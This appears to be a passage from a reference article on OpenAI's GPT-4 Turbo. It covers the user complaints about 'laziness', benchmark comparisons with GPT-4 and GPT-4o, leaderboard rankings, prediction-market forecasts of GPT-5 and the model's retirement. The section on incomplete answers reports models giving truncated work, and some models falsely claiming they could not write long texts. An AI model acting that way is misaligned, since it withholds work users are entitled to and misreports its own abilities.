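An unintended effect of training is the most likely cause. OpenAI said that different training runs, even with the same data, can produce models that differ noticeably in writing style and in their tendency to refuse requests. GPT-4 had already changed sharply between snapshots. Digital Trends reported that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley found its accuracy on one mathematical task fell from 97.6% to 2.4% between March and June 2023. If OpenAI could not fully predict such changes, an update meant to reduce laziness could have increased it. But this is an inference from what OpenAI said about training in general, and the company never named a cause for this case.

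Some of the apparent decline may have been in users' perception. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, had suggested earlier in 2023 that heavy users might think a model was getting worse when it was not. Language models' answers also vary, and people are more likely to post about a bad answer than a good one. The lazy comments that Aider counted were real, but perception could explain some of the belief that they were becoming more common.

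A change in a model's behavior can disrupt users' work even if the model is as capable as before. The newsletter AI Snake Oil pointed out that users spend a lot of effort finding prompts that work, and that software built on the API may break when the model starts to respond differently.

### Incomplete answers from later models

Later studies found the same problem in models from several companies. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) asked GPT-4o for eight challenges in AI alignment and got five. When they asked for a 1,000-word essay, it wrote 326 words. When also told to be as detailed as possible, it wrote 988. A DeepSeek model went from 130 words to 712 on the same task. The study used only three prompts, and the researchers changed a randomness setting along with the instruction, so it is weak evidence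 of how often this happens or how well the instruction works.

*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger test, with 26 models and 10,800 requests for texts of 16 to 8,192 words. Its score penalizes short answers more than long ones. When a request gives an exact length, a text that is 50% too short scores 8 out of 100, and one that is 50% too long scores 37. On such requests, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60, and GPT-4o averaged 49.1.

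Most models followed length instructions reasonably well for short texts but much worse for long ones. Zhang and colleagues found that models were bad at estimating how many words they had already written, which may be part of the reason. Some also stopped early or responded, falsely, that they couldn't write so much. Neither study included GPT-4 Turbo, and writing a text of the wrong length differs from leaving out a piece of code. But if models from many companies give incomplete answers, the laziness users complained about in 2023 does not need an explanation specific to OpenAI.

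## Its place between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the forecasts of what came next

GPT-4 Turbo was OpenAI's newest general-purpose model for six months, from DevDay until GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024. The table below compares it with the models on either side. The scores come from the catalogue of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. *GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)* provides those for GPT-4 and the first GPT-4 Turbo, and *GPT-4 Turbo (Apr 2024)* and *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)* provide those for the other two columns.

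| | GPT-4 | First GPT-4 Turbo | April GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 14 March 2023 | 6 November 2023 | 9 April 2024 | 13 May 2024 |
| Context window (tokens) | 8,192 (32,768 at twice the price) | 128,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| Price per million tokens, input / output | $30 / $60 | $10 / $30 | $10 / $30 | $5 / $15 |
| Inputs in the API | Text | Text (images through a separate model) | Text and images | Text and images |
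| Epoch's index | 122 | 125 | 126 | 128 |
| GPQA Diamond | 36% | 42% | 47% | 49% |
| MMLU | 86% | 80% | 81% | 84% |
| MATH Level 5 | – | 40% | 47% | 51% |

GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25% on average. MMLU has easier multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems from a set of math competition problems.

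The index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI infers how hard each benchmark is from the results of all the models tested on it. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A ten-point gain should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

### What the mixed scores show

The first GPT-4 Turbo is exactly halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the index, but three points is a small gap. Epoch puts the August 2024 GPT-4o one point below the version it replaced and gives the November 2024 version a range of about six points.

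From GPT-4 to the first GPT-4 Turbo, the score on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, rose by six points, while the MMLU score fell by six. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the gain is about 12 more correct answers and could be luck. The 13-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-4o is much harder to attribute to chance.

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so luck can't explain the fall, but a difference in testing might. Epoch takes some scores from developers' own reports and others from independent tests, and the 86% matches the figure OpenAI published for GPT-4. Developers tend to choose prompts that suit their model. GPT-4 Turbo may have known a little less than GPT-4, as a cheaper model might, but these two scores are poor evidence of that. The safest reading of the table is that OpenAI cut the price by about two thirds without making the model worse overall, and that the model improved at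 mathematics and science between its first version and the April one.

Epoch labels the first entry "Nov 2023" but gives its release date as 25 January 2024, when OpenAI released the second preview, so the scores could belong to either snapshot.

The date also affects one of Epoch AI's findings. Epoch reports that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since, and that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, was less than a third as long. But the first GPT-4 Turbo ranked first when it came out. If it came out in January 2024, GPT-4 had led for just over ten months. If it came out in November 2023, GPT-4 had led for under eight months, which would still be the record, but o1's lead of a little over three months was more than a third of that.

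### Claude 3 Opus and the Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by a group called LMSYS, rates models by which answers people prefer. Visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. OpenAI's GPT-4 models had held first place for about a year when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook them in late March 2024, according to The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024).

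MSPoweruser's *Claude 3 Opus beats OpenAI's GPT-4 in important chatbot ranking* gives the ratings as 1253 and 1251. Under the Elo formula, a model that leads by *d* points should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of its contests. A two-point lead gives 50.3%, so voters had almost no preference between the two models. The result mattered mainly because no other company had matched OpenAI before. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, was reassured that the best models no longer all came from OpenAI, though rivals had needed a year to catch up.

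GPT-4 Turbo returned to first place about two weeks later. On 11 April, two days after OpenAI released the stable version, LMSYS announced that this version led the leaderboard, based on more than 8,000 votes. On 13 April it also ranked first for coding and for English, with Claude 3 Opus second overall and the November preview third, as Hi-Network (2024) reported.

However, Claude 3 Opus kept its lead on prompts of more than 500 tokens, even though OpenAI had promoted GPT-4 Turbo for its long inputs. This is weak evidence of how the models handle very long documents, because 500 tokens is only 0.4% of GPT-4 Turbo's window and users of a public website rarely submit book-length prompts.

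The April GPT-4 Turbo and an Anthropic model dated 29 February 2024, evidently Claude 3 Opus, both score 126 on Epoch's index, which supports the view that they were about equally capable. Both score 47% on GPQA Diamond. Claude 3 Opus is ahead on MMLU, with 85% against 81%, but well behind on MATH Level 5, with 37% against 47%.

OpenAI also faced competition on price. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in Anthropic's new family, cost about a tenth as much as GPT-4, and Arena voters rated it about as highly as the original GPT-4 of March 2023.

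### OpenAI's case for GPT-4o

The stable GPT-4 Turbo had been out for 34 days when OpenAI announced its successor, GPT‑4o. In *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), the company wrote that the new model matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, did significantly better in other languages, ran twice as fast and cost half as much. Developers also got rate limits five times as high.

Epoch's scores fit the claim that GPT-4o matches GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o scored two to four points higher than the April GPT-4 Turbo on all three benchmarks in the table. It also did better on Aider's refactoring tasks. OpenAI nevertheless asked users to report tasks on which GPT-4 Turbo was still better, so it evidently expected some.

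For many languages the price fell by much more than half, because OpenAI had also changed how the model divides text into tokens. OpenAI's sample sentence in Hindi took 31 tokens instead of 90, so at half the price per token it cost 83% less. The English version went from 27 tokens to 24 and cost 56% less. OpenAI chose these very short sentences itself, so savings on ordinary documents may have differed. Because each sentence took fewer tokens, more text also fitted into the same 128,000-token window.

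The "o" in GPT-4o stands for "omni". In ChatGPT's earlier voice mode, one model turned speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third model turned the reply into speech. With GPT-4 this took 5.4 seconds on average, and the model writing the reply received only text, without tone of voice or background noise. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on text, images and sound together, and it could respond in 0.32 seconds on average. But developers at first got only text and image input, which the April version of GPT-4 Turbo already had. For them, GPT-4o was mostly a faster and cheaper GPT-4 Turbo, and the main reason to stay with the older model was that their prompts already worked with it.

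### Forecasts of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Within weeks of DevDay, people were betting on when OpenAI would release something better. On a prediction market, a share in "GPT-5 comes out before 2025" might pay $1 if that happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose the share costs 62 cents. Someone who puts the chance at 70% expects to gain 8 cents by buying, which pushes the price up, while someone who puts it at 50% will sell, which pushes the price down. The price at which buyers and sellers balance is therefore a rough estimate of the probability, here 62%, though it is less reliable when few people trade.

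Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, while Manifold's main markets use play money. On Metaculus, which is not a market, users submit probabilities or dates, and the site combines them into a community forecast.

Every question has written rules. When the event happens or the deadline passes, someone resolves the question by applying the rules and declaring an outcome. On Manifold, the person who wrote the question usually does this. Traders who hold shares in that outcome then get paid.

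Few of the surviving prices have a date. One that does comes from a LessWrong post of 12 December 2023, *When will GPT-5 come out?* (2023), which recorded a 62% chance on Manifold that GPT-5 would be out before 2025. It was not. A standard way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

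(0.62 − 0)² = 0.38

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25, so this forecast did worse than a 50% guess would have. A single score is weak evidence, though, because even good forecasters are wrong 38% of the time when they say 62%.

The post compared the market with the history of the GPT series. The gap between versions had roughly doubled each time, and if that continued, GPT-5 would arrive at the start of 2029. If GPT-5 took only as long as GPT-4 had, it would arrive at the end of 2025. Metaculus forecasters expected an announcement in September 2024. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 11 months later than the forecasters expected, less than five months before the date based on GPT-4's gap, and more than three years before the date based on doubling.

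Traders had probably misjudged how far along OpenAI was. On 28 May 2024 the company announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model". Within hours, the probability traders gave to a GPT-5 release that year fell from 68% to 50%, according to Manifold's *Will we find out by 2026 that OpenAI abandoned an attempt*. The question's author wrote that people had commonly believed the training began in 2023. Even 50% was too high, since GPT-5 was not released in 2024. In the last trades on Polymarket's question about a 2024 release, a bet that it would happen cost a tenth of a cent. People had traded $733,000 on that question, according to Struct, which displays Polymarket's data.

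Traders made the opposite mistake with GPT-4.5. Around mid-January 2025, they gave a 23% chance to a model "unquestionably named" GPT-4.5 by the middle of that year, according to the related questions on Manifold's *Will OpenAI announce a model with a name containing the string "GPT-4b*. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February (*Introducing GPT‑4.5*, 2025). The forecast's Brier score is 0.59, the worst of these examples.

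The Metaculus forecasters later did better on GPT-5. An undated copy of Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023), a question by a user called H559, has a median of 5 July 2025 and puts half the probability between 1 May and 30 September. The announcement came a month after the median, well inside that range. The forecasters still saw a one-in-four chance of an announcement before 1 May, so they must have made this forecast at least three months ahead. A much smaller error can decide a yes-or-no question. Manifold's *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025) resolved to No because the model came out a week after the deadline.

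### Which model counts as GPT-4.5?

All of these questions depended on what OpenAI called its models, and it did not name them consistently. OpenAI gave GPT-3.5 a new number because it was better than GPT-3, but kept the 4 for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

Rumors made the "Turbo" label more confusing. In December 2023, ChatGPT began identifying itself to some users as "gpt-4.5-turbo". The Decoder's *Rumors say OpenAI could release GPT-4.5 in December* got the same answer but warned that it might be made up. Willison confirmed that in March 2024 Bing returned a link to a missing page on OpenAI's website, whose preview announced a GPT-4.5 Turbo with a 256,000-token context window. OpenAI never released a model of that name.

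Some question writers decided in advance that names with added suffixes would count. Manifold's *When will OpenAI release GPT-4.5?* would have accepted "GPT4.5o", and a Polymarket question on the release date of GPT-5 would have accepted "ChatGPT-5o", according to Struct.

A successor with an entirely different name was harder for forecasting questions to handle. Manifold's *Is there a Kalshi/Polymarket arbitrage regarding the GPT-5 release?* compared the rules of two real-money markets. Kalshi required a model named GPT-5 and ruled out a "spiritual successor" under another name. Polymarket also accepted a model that followed GPT-4 in the way that GPT-4 had followed GPT-3. If OpenAI had released such a model in 2024 under another name, it would have counted on Polymarket but not on Kalshi. Manifold traders gave a 96% chance that the two sites would agree.

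Manifold's *When will GPT 5 be released?* used a compromise. If OpenAI dropped its numbering and clearly had no plans for a GPT-5, the next flagship would count under any name. It would not count if a GPT-5 still seemed to be on the way. This rule is sensible, but whoever resolves the question must judge what OpenAI intends. OpenAI's o1, released in the second half of 2024, shows that this difficulty was real. It took first place on Epoch's index but had a name outside the GPT series.

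GPT-4o caused a dispute over Manifold's *How much will gpt-4.5 inference cost?*, which used "gpt-4.5" for any model that OpenAI clearly announced as a more capable new generation. One trader quoted GPT-4o's prices, bought shares and suggested that the question could now resolve. Someone replied that the question had been written after GPT-4o came out. The author also refused, saying that GPT-4o was worse than GPT-4 Turbo on several benchmarks, "or at least not clearly superior", and that the question's description already listed GPT-4o and its price for comparison. The description was enough to settle the matter, but the benchmarks alone would have been debatable, because GPT-4o beats GPT-4 Turbo by only two points on Epoch's index and nobody had said how large an improvement makes a new generation.

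A price on "GPT-5 before 2025" therefore combined at least two forecasts, about how fast OpenAI would make progress and what it would call the result. We can't tell from the December 2023 price of 62% how much traders expected of the technology.

### Retirement

OpenAI retired GPT-4 Turbo in two steps, each with six months' notice. On 26 September 2025, it told developers that it would shut down a group of older models with declining usage, including the November 2023 and January 2024 previews of GPT-4 Turbo and the gpt-4-turbo-preview alias. These went offline on 26 March 2026, and OpenAI recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 as replacements. On 22 April 2026, it announced the retirement of the stable version and its alias, gpt-4-turbo, and it removed both on 23 October.

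The November preview, gpt-4-1106-preview, appears under both dates. OpenAI may have listed it a second time by mistake, or some customers may have kept access after March. The company says it can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model, but it does not explain this case.

The October shutdown also covered the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 and the first GPT-4o, so the three generations in the table above, released over 14 months, left the API on the same day. OpenAI named gpt-5.6-sol as the substitute for all of them. Because OpenAI never released GPT-4 Turbo's parameters, developers can't run it on their own computers to repeat the tests of its recall or laziness.

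By late 2026, the best score on Epoch's index was 173, 47 points above the April GPT-4 Turbo and 48 above the first version. By comparison, GPT-4o scored six points higher than GPT-4. The April version shared first place when it came out and now ranks 177th of 248 models. On GPQA Diamond, the best score has risen from the April version's 47% to 97%.

The evaluation group METR measures the length of task, in the time a human expert needs for it, at which a model fails half the time. For the April GPT-4 Turbo, this is 6 minutes 34 seconds. The longest time in Epoch's catalogue is 17 hours 25 minutes, which is about 160 times as long, or a little over seven doublings. When Epoch launched its index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling, so a 47-point gain would have suggested more than nine. Either the relationship has changed or METR has not yet measured the model with the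 highest index score.
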